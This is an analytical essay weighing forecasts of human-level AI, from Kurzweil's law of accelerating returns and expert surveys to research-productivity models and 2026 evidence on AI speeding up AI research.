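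In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more general version of the argument. Theorists are used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, and they learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first. He writes that human-level AI has many such easier questions that nobody can answer yet. If forced to guess, he would expect "many more centuries or millennia". Allen and Greaves, and Linden in the case of the brain, also argue that understanding is what is missing, but they offer an explanation for why it comes slowly.

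In a comment under Aaronson's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that not knowing how to build AI is very weak evidence about when someone will. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. This is a good objection to estimating a date from one's own puzzlement, and Aaronson partly concedes it, since he says that even the best mathematicians couldn't tell how far they were from proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But it doesn't support an early date either. A list of missing breakthroughs justifies wide uncertainty rather than a date as specific as Brooks's 2200 or Kurzweil's 2029.

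### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. In both cases the researchers were to consider whether it could be done, not whether employers would adopt it. Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

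| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2138 date matches the 122 years, counted from 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet the even-odds dates for tasks and for jobs differ by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The same survey can therefore be cited for an expert estimate of a century or of a few decades, depending on the question chosen.

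Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of difficult examples may have led people to give later dates. Grace and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

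Even a smaller change in wording shifts the dates. Half the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave the year by which an event would be 50% likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a stated year. For all tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

The 2116 date for occupations is a view that few researchers hold. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that individual forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one close to certain that machines will be able to do every job by then and the other close to certain that they won't. A 50% date falls between the two. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and used medians, he got even odds in 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He also checked 20 articles that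 cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported the date for tasks or the date for occupations, and six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks.

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for tasks barely changed, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Then, in little more than a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. A forecast that can change by almost half a century that quickly is weak evidence for any particular date, but the size and direction of the change suggest that many researchers had expected slower progress. The 2023 dates appear to be the latest published. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, lists the results of a fourth survey, run in 2024, as "coming soon".

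A different panel has since answered a question that avoids some of these problems. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panelists would agree that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The question combines tasks with occupations and leaves out physical jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, leaving a 20% chance that it would happen later or never. If it did happen before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050.

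## The law of accelerating returns, premise by premise

Kurzweil's conversion works only if the rate of progress keeps rising. He expects it to because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a claim about all evolutionary processes, among which he counts technology. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues roughly as follows:

1. Better tools build better tools. Engineers use today's computers to design faster ones, for example.
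2. Success attracts resources. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it.
3. Each method follows an S-curve. Its results grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as it nears its limits.
4. A new method takes over when the old one tires, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.
5. Technology as a whole therefore keeps growing exponentially, even though no single method does.

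Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth usually stops when a resource runs out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. But he thinks the resources that technology draws on are almost unlimited: the tools people have already made and the ever-changing conditions in which they try out new ideas. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to matter only in a couple of centuries. He also says the law "applies to all of technology", so evidence from outside computing counts for or against it.

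### What the equations assume

Kurzweil turned the premises about tools and resources into a small model. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = C1 W

dW/dt = C2 V

Together these give dW/dt = C1 C2 W, so knowledge grows by a constant percentage. If W0 is the knowledge at the start, the solution is an ordinary exponential:

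W = W0 e^(C1 C2 t)

Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, as e^(at). Knowledge now grows at the rate dW/dt = C1 C2 e^(at) W, which means that its percentage growth rate rises exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential:

W = W0 exp((C1 C2 / a)(e^(at) − 1))

The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001 grows more slowly than a double exponential. It raises a constant to a multiple of t, then raises the result to another multiple of t, so the exponent is proportional to t². The percentage growth rate therefore rises by only the same amount each year. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives a correct double exponential.

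The choice of curve makes a large difference over a century. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to 20th-century computers, and extended to 2100 it reaches about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000. A curve whose exponent grows with t², where t is years since 1900, reaches about 10^53 if it matches Kurzweil's curve in 1900 and 2000. An ordinary exponential matched at the same two dates reaches about 10^24. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that by 2023 actual computers were already at about a hundredth of the level given by Kurzweil's curve.

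The model also fits Kurzweil's data badly. In the fitted curve, the percentage growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. In the model, that rate is proportional to spending on computing, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold in the 20th century. Kurzweil put this spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply around $280 billion a year in 1900, when the industry made adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Spending must have grown far faster than that, so each extra dollar must have bought much less progress than the model assumes. Kurzweil calls the model simplified, but critics who think research gets harder dispute this assumption in particular.

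Suppose knowledge, W, grows as dW/dt = k W^p, where p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up new discoveries. Even ordinary exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, as Kurzweil's basic model assumes. The table shows how much knowledge multiplies for other values of p, starting from 7% annual growth in every case.

| p | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 times | 20 times |
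| 0.9 | 20 times | 202 times |
| 1 | 33 times | 1,097 times |
| 1.1 | 74 times | about 169,000 times |
| 2 | Infinite after 14 years | – |

Better tools help build better tools in every row of the table, but growth is exponential in only one row. Kurzweil considers values above 1 in the appendix and sets them aside because infinite knowledge seems impossible in a finite universe, but he doesn't consider values below 1. He thinks his assumption is conservative because the effects of independent inventions multiply, as when a computer gets both a faster chip design and a better algorithm. That is a fair point about how inventions combine, but it doesn't show how hard the next one is to find.

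### S-curves and successive methods

The equations contain no S-curves at all, so the claim that new methods will always arrive in time has to rest on history. Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, thinks history points the other way. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential in natural growth is the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to the amount achieved so far and to the amount still remaining below a ceiling M:

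X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here α sets the steepness and t0 is the midpoint, when X is half of M. Long before the midpoint, the ceiling has almost no effect. The table uses Modis's example of an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, and adds an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
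| 20 | 4.98 | 4.95 | 4.74 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 35.5 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 272 | 214 | 73 |
| 80 | 2,009 | 668 | 95 |

Up to year 20 the curves differ by 5% at most, which the noise in real data would easily hide. Someone with only those twenty years of data couldn't tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone how high it was.

Modis's fits to world population show how wide the uncertainty can be. In *The Singularity Myth*, an earlier review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) fitted a logistic curve to population data from the 20th century and another to data from the past two thousand years. The first levels off at 9 billion people and the second at 1.75 trillion.

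Growth has already passed some of the ceilings he predicted. He expected internet use to stop at 72% of Americans, and more than nine in ten are now online. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before leveling off. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. He also called his S-curve for US oil production excellent, but drillers then adopted hydraulic fracturing and raised annual output to record levels.

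The oil case is what Kurzweil's fourth premise predicts. He says that new methods have sustained the growth of computing at least four times, as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But those transitions are few and all in one industry, and in other industries the new method failed to take over. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Engineers developed supersonic flight, but Concorde was too expensive to be widely adopted and was retired in 2003.

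Modis also replies that a series of S-curves can add up to a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. He therefore reads shrinking product lifetimes as a sign of exhaustion, while Kurzweil reads them as acceleration. If a computer maker's product names change three times as often as they used to, the technology is about 87% exhausted according to Modis's model.

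The shortening alone doesn't establish either reading. Modis's two examples had fixed limits, the number of stable elements and the size of Italy. Kurzweil also accepts that growth in computing has an outer limit, so he and Modis disagree about how far away it is. Fitting an S-curve or an exponential to the early data can't settle that.

### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's evidence that the acceleration is billions of years old is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in his 2005 book. It plots major events in biology and technology, with the time since each event on one logarithmic axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

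The choice of events is the chart's main weakness. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised this problem before the book came out, in *Postscript Re* (Edge, 2000), an addition to an earlier essay. He considered whether such trends predict anything or just connect arbitrarily chosen dots. Lanier saw bursts of discovery rather than steady acceleration, with one in physics around 1900 and another in biology a century later. The biologist PZ Myers objects that the chart counts the arrival of mammals, primates and humans as innovations. One could pick similar branching points in the ancestry of cows, he says, and cows would then have progressed as fast as we did for the first few billion years.

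To answer the charge that he had selected events arbitrarily, Kurzweil combined 15 lists of key events from different sources. But Modis, who had collected the data, says the lists were much less independent than that suggests. Of the 14 sets of milestones he had found, one came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He says the other 12 sets heavily influenced both. Some of the remaining data were also weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of 13 of the others.

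Even independent lists would share a bias, because people remember more of the recent past. Modis himself raises this problem in the 2012 chapter, after someone told him that Facebook deserved a place beside the internet. His merged list has 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. On average, each one is a little less than half as far from the present as the one before. Events on a list with that pattern seem to speed up toward the compiler's own time, and would do so even if a medieval chronicler with the same bias had compiled it.

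Technology surely changes faster now than in the Stone Age, when tool designs lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The chart can't show how much faster, or when the acceleration will lead to anything.

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of Kurzweil's book, noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that it implied major inventions about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that such a chart can't be extended. Its time axis counts backward from the present on a logarithmic scale, so it has no room for the future. He said the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one in his chart of how quickly Americans adopted the telephone, radio and Web. His reply is correct, but it means the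 forecast depends on those few adoption times.

Modis did put his milestones into a form that allows a forecast. An exponential fitted to them predicted the next ones for 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022. A logistic curve predicted the next for 2033 and another for 2078. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a later update, reports that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. Modis is assessing his own forecasts, and someone who counts large language models as a milestone would say that his logistic was more than a decade late. Still, nobody has seen a world-changing invention every six days, so the exponential has clearly failed on these data.

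### Does an exponential have a special moment?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, drew a broader lesson from Drum's chart. He wrote on his website, The Technium, that if something is growing exponentially, the point at which it seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now." This is because an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, the graph of its next ten years has the same shape as the graph of its last ten. The values are 1,024 times as large, but rescaling the vertical axis makes the two graphs identical.

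Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where the curve becomes explosive. Modis drew the same exponential on four vertical scales and found that he could place the knee anywhere from year 7 to year 70.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and has no mathematical break. He said the singularity is a metaphor based on a black hole's event horizon, beyond which an outside observer can't see, not on a point of infinite density. In his view, a moment is special because of the level the technology has reached, as in his example of the internet's growth.

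This is a good answer, but it means Kurzweil must separately establish which level of a technology will transform society, because the law of accelerating returns predicts only when the technology will reach a given level. For AI, he does this mainly by estimating how much computing a brain performs. If he has the threshold wrong, even a perfect forecast of the curve will give the wrong date.

Modis also tried to use the knee to forecast growth, despite having shown that it is arbitrary. In 2006 he concluded from past S-curves that a technology at its knee could grow less than a hundredfold more. In 2012 he revised this to a factor of at most 14. But the position of the knee depends on who dates it. Modis put the start of the population explosion at 28% of the final ceiling when he dated it himself, and at 8% when he followed certain historians.

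### How well technology trends predict

In 2011, Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't." In his reply, Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He argued that the combined result of many research projects is predictable in the same way, even though each project is not.

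Researchers can test whether technology trends hold up this well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the inflation-adjusted costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to energy and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and checking its predictions against what happened next. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

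Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and their errors were usually in the same direction. The two laws perform similarly because production tends to grow exponentially, so it doubles at roughly regular intervals.

If Moore's law is correct, costs fall simply as time passes. Under Wright's law, they fall because people keep making more, and progress slows if production stops growing exponentially. Kurzweil's whole argument would then depend on his premise that success attracts resources. Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell which law was right because they had too few cases in which production didn't grow exponentially.

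*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examined 66 technologies and found that 53 were clearly getting cheaper. The table gives some of the average rates of decline, converted into the time it takes for the cost to halve.

| Technology | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 7 years |
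| Cars (US) | 9 years |
| PVC plastic | 10 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 14 years |
| Milk (US) | about 35 years |
| Crude oil | No clear improvement |
| Nuclear electricity | Cost rose |

This supports Kurzweil in one respect, because exponential improvement is common and isn't confined to computing. But only five of the 66 technologies halved in cost within two years: DNA sequencing, transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Kurzweil draws many of his examples from this fast group. The typical improving technology took about ten years to halve in cost. Kurzweil also uses a ten-year doubling, but for the rate at which one basic method replaces another, not for the cost of making a familiar product.

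The 13 technologies without a clear improvement include gasoline, corn, cane sugar, gas pipelines and gas-fired power plants. Some of their records cover only about ten years, too short to rule out slow progress. The evidence is clearer for nuclear electricity, whose cost in the US rose two- or threefold, and for coal, which costs about as much as it did in 1890 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and his co-workers also looked at more than a hundred minerals, and none changed in price by as much as tenfold over a century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) accordingly treats commodities separately from technologies. If the law covered all of technology, nuclear power would be a serious exception.

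For the 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The trends were consistent enough to be useful, but the errors were larger for forecasts further ahead. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test them.

These errors fit a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost equals last year's plus a steady trend and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. In a gas, by contrast, the random motions of a huge number of molecules average out almost perfectly. Technology trends are therefore much less reliable than Kurzweil's comparison with thermodynamics implies.

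Solar power shows how large the errors can be. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied in 2013, gives a 2.7-fold fall in the cost of solar modules over ten years, with a typical error of about a factor of two either way. They gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Nagy and colleagues, using data up to 2009, predicted that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11, which allows for an error of about fivefold in either direction.

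Both databases also leave out most failures, because people rarely keep cost records for products that never caught on. And every series begins after someone has invented the product. A forecaster can use the data to predict how fast solar modules will get cheaper, but not how long it will take to develop something that nobody yet knows how to make, such as a working theory of memory.

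## Whether harder problems cancel out better tools

The equation dW/dt = k W^p, in which p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up discovery, leaves out how much effort goes into research. Economists who study growth often add that effort as a separate factor, in a form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = S A^φ

A is the level of a technology and S is the research effort going into it. The exponent φ (phi) takes the place of p. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier on balance, because researchers inherit better tools. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder, because the easy ones have already been made. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and a given amount of effort always adds the same amount of progress.

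With constant effort, growth is exponential if φ = 1, as Kurzweil assumes, and linear if φ = 0. If φ = −1, A grows as the square root of time, so reaching twice the level takes about four times as long. Every row in this table starts with A at 1 and growing 7% a year.

| φ | Growth with constant effort | Level after 100 years | Effort needed by year 100 to keep growing at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential | 1,097 | No increase |
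| 0.5 | Square of time | 20 | 33 times |
| 0 | Linear | 8 | 1,097 times |
| −1 | Square root of time | 3.9 | 1.2 million times |

For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, research effort has to grow at 1 − φ times that rate. When φ is below 1, exponential progress is possible, but only while research effort also grows exponentially. Kurzweil can accept that, since he expects success to attract resources, but his curve then lasts only as long as those resources keep growing that way.

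### Eighteen times the effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divided a technology's growth rate by that number to get its research productivity. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

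"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. Keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in that field has halved about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth.

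The economy-wide figure could be misleading because total research effort can rise without ideas getting harder to find. This would happen if researchers spread out over more products, since each product might get no more attention than before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual firms and single products, including chips and four crops. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020), which also found declines in research productivity in China and Germany.

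The chip figures also give a rough value for φ. Between 1971 and 2014, effort grew by about 7% a year and the number of transistors on a chip by about 35%, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. If effort had stopped growing, the doubling time would have risen from two years to four in about 15 years. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives a φ of about −2, which means progress would slow much more sharply if effort stopped growing. Because the two values differ so much, neither is a good guide to research on the brain.

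How productivity is measured matters even more. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. The number of transistors added each year per researcher therefore rose more than 100,000-fold, while research productivity measured in percentages fell 18-fold. This is evidence against Kurzweil's φ of 1, but it is at least as strong evidence against a φ of 0.

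Guzey, an independent researcher, objects to the economy-wide part of the study because it relies on total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. That figure depends on recessions and regulations as well as on ideas. Research spending is also a rough measure of effort toward any one goal, since chipmakers' research budgets pay for lowering power use as well as for fitting more transistors on a chip. And research could have become less productive because institutions got worse at organizing it, rather than because the problems got harder. These objections cast more doubt on the study's exact numbers than on the direction of the trend. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy compares the study with evidence from other papers and concludes that innovation does get harder in most cases.

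### Linear results from exponential inputs

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks science as a whole shows the same pattern. In a 2017 essay on why he finds an intelligence explosion implausible, he treated civilization as a system that has been improving itself for centuries. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes him as concluding that this process advances "at a roughly linear pace", held back by bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In the interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

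Chollet (2012) had earlier simulated a field of research in *The Singularity is not coming*. The field holds 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and make the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact that their effort allows. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averages 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential and argues that an exponentially growing number of scientists can only just offset it.

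But the numbers don't fall by a constant factor. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, and the third achieves 79% as much as the second. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) grow almost exactly as the square root of the number of researchers, which is the pattern for φ = −1. This also follows from the model's geometry, until researchers have found about two thirds of the total impact. Up to that point, if effort grew exponentially, progress would also grow exponentially, at half the rate of effort. Chollet's simulation shows research getting much harder, but it doesn't produce his linear result.

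Exponential growth in inputs produces linear progress only if each equal step forward multiplies the resources needed for the next. Computer chess seems to fit this pattern. Princeton CITP shows that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing skill, rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity reports similar findings for Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

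The straight line depends on the Elo scale, however. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which makes the odds about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Both scales are valid, and linear progress in Elo was enough for computers to beat Kasparov.

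There is no agreed scale for measuring Chollet's broader evidence. He says that we didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, which is hard to dispute. He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists didn't rate recent discoveries much higher, even though science had grown enormously. This supports the claim that research yields less per scientist, at least as scientists judge importance. Crivello replies that civilization's progress has already been exponential, which is true of some measures, such as economic output.

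In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's inference from human science to AI. He argues that chimpanzees' smaller brains leave them with far less power over their surroundings than people have. A century of science in which the number of human researchers grew doesn't show what happens when the researchers themselves become smarter. This is a gap in Chollet's argument, although the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show how hard it is to build a smarter researcher.

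In 2012, Chollet modeled a self-improving AI whose progress slows toward zero. This result follows directly from his assumption that each discovery would have a smaller impact than the last by a constant factor, which makes the total impact finite however fast the AI works. He grants that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain.

### Does difficulty rise faster than intelligence?

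Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, made a related argument in 2014. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

A reader of Naam's worked out what happens over many generations of AI. He assumed that an AI of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the next generations reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and none passes 4.

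The ceiling comes from assuming that each generation does a fixed amount of work and starts from scratch. Real engineers build on the previous design. If the work accumulates and an AI works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, the same square law gives linear growth with no ceiling. Linear growth isn't an explosion, so Naam is partly right, but difficulty would have to rise much more steeply to nearly stop progress.

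The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam's posts and disputes the assumption that important problems are as hard as theory suggests. Mathematicians often prove only that a problem is hard in the worst case or hard to solve perfectly. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famous example, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. Gwern adds that an AI could obtain more computers, and that a small advantage in skill can have large consequences. Naam's own example, protein folding, proved much easier than he implied. The AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict most protein structures well without simulating the physics exactly.

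These replies show that Naam's square law might not apply, but they don't establish what law does apply to AI research. The answer matters most if AI itself does the research.

### When AI supplies the research effort

So far S has come from people. For most of history, better technology led to more people, because better farming fed more of them, and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. Better technology no longer leads to more people, as birth rates have fallen in rich countries. AI could restore this feedback, because better AI means more and better researchers.

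In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets out how this changes the equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. If H is human effort and c converts AI efficiency into research effort, then:

dA/dt = (H + cA)^λ A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. While cA is small, people do nearly all the research and the old equation holds. Once AI does nearly all of it, growth depends on A^(φ + λ), so the exponent on A rises by λ.

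| φ | AI does the research, no duplication (λ = 1) | AI does the research, heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster than exponential | Faster than exponential |
| 0.5 | Faster than exponential | Exponential |
| 0 | Exponential | Square of time |
| −1 | Linear | Slower than linear |

Research can therefore get harder and still accelerate. Kurzweil's critics are right that φ below 1 rules out exponential growth from constant human effort, but when AI does the research, exponential growth requires that φ + λ be at least 1. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a similar threshold from the researcher Tom Davidson, above which each doubling of software efficiency comes faster than the last and below which each takes longer.

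The same equation doesn't apply to neuroscience. AI can add to the effort to understand the brain, but a better theory of memory doesn't automatically produce more AI researchers. Without that feedback loop, the exponent stays at φ. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake amounts to a claim that φ is low.

Where the exponent exceeds 1, the equation makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord doesn't expect that to happen, and he adds a constraint that most such models leave out, which is the time it takes to design, train and test each new system. If each trip around the loop takes at least three months, no improvement in the designs can make progress infinite by any particular date. Growth could still be extremely fast, since multiplying capability by ten every three months would multiply it by 10,000 in a year.

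Naam now argues from data that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with the hardest ones. In terms of the equation, he thinks λ is small for the problems that matter most.

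### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

The AI company Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its work AI has automated, but the share of work automated doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go only about a third faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what AI does.

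The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks readers made too much of Anthropic's chart. He notes that the highest of Anthropic's automation levels was still at 0%, and that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress. He cites software engineering, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, but teams shipped products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task.

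Measuring the pace directly is more useful here than measuring a share of tasks. The research group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup.

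The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That is evidence against Chollet's view that bottlenecks promptly cancel any gain. But a one-time increase in S would also produce a single doubling of the pace. We could conclude that φ + λ exceeds 1 only if the pace kept rising as AI improved, without computing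 power growing any faster.

Benchmarks show fast progress on some parts of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a discovery is easier than making one, and φ depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. Narayanan and his colleagues found limits in the creativity and judgment of AI agents doing open-ended research, though he grants that AI could overcome these limits in the near future.

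### Who pays for the effort?

Research also costs money, and cheaper computing doesn't guarantee that people will spend more on it. When Quiggin reposted his review of Kurzweil, he pointed readers to the last part, which is about demand for computing.

The argument, which he first set out in *Singularity draft review* (2005), depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, while at 0.5 they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

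If the elasticity stays above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and its rapid progress spreads to the activities that use it. If it stays below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because growth continues at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1. In 2005 he put it slightly above 1.

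He applied this to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), published at the end of November. He wrote that either superintelligent agents will take over the economy, or AI will transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics while most of the money invested in data centers is lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing signs that spending on AI use had leveled off, but said nobody could be sure.

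If he is right, Kurzweil's premise that success attracts resources would fail for AI, and research budgets might stop growing. That would slow a field that depends on human researchers, since their wages don't fall. But a flat budget can still buy more AI labor every year. If the cost of that labor halves each year, the same money buys about a thousand times as much after ten years, although duplicated work and the cost of experiments would reduce the benefit.

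## Matching the computing power of the brain

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil got his target for human-level AI, the brain's speed in calculations per second (cps), by multiplying three numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 cps

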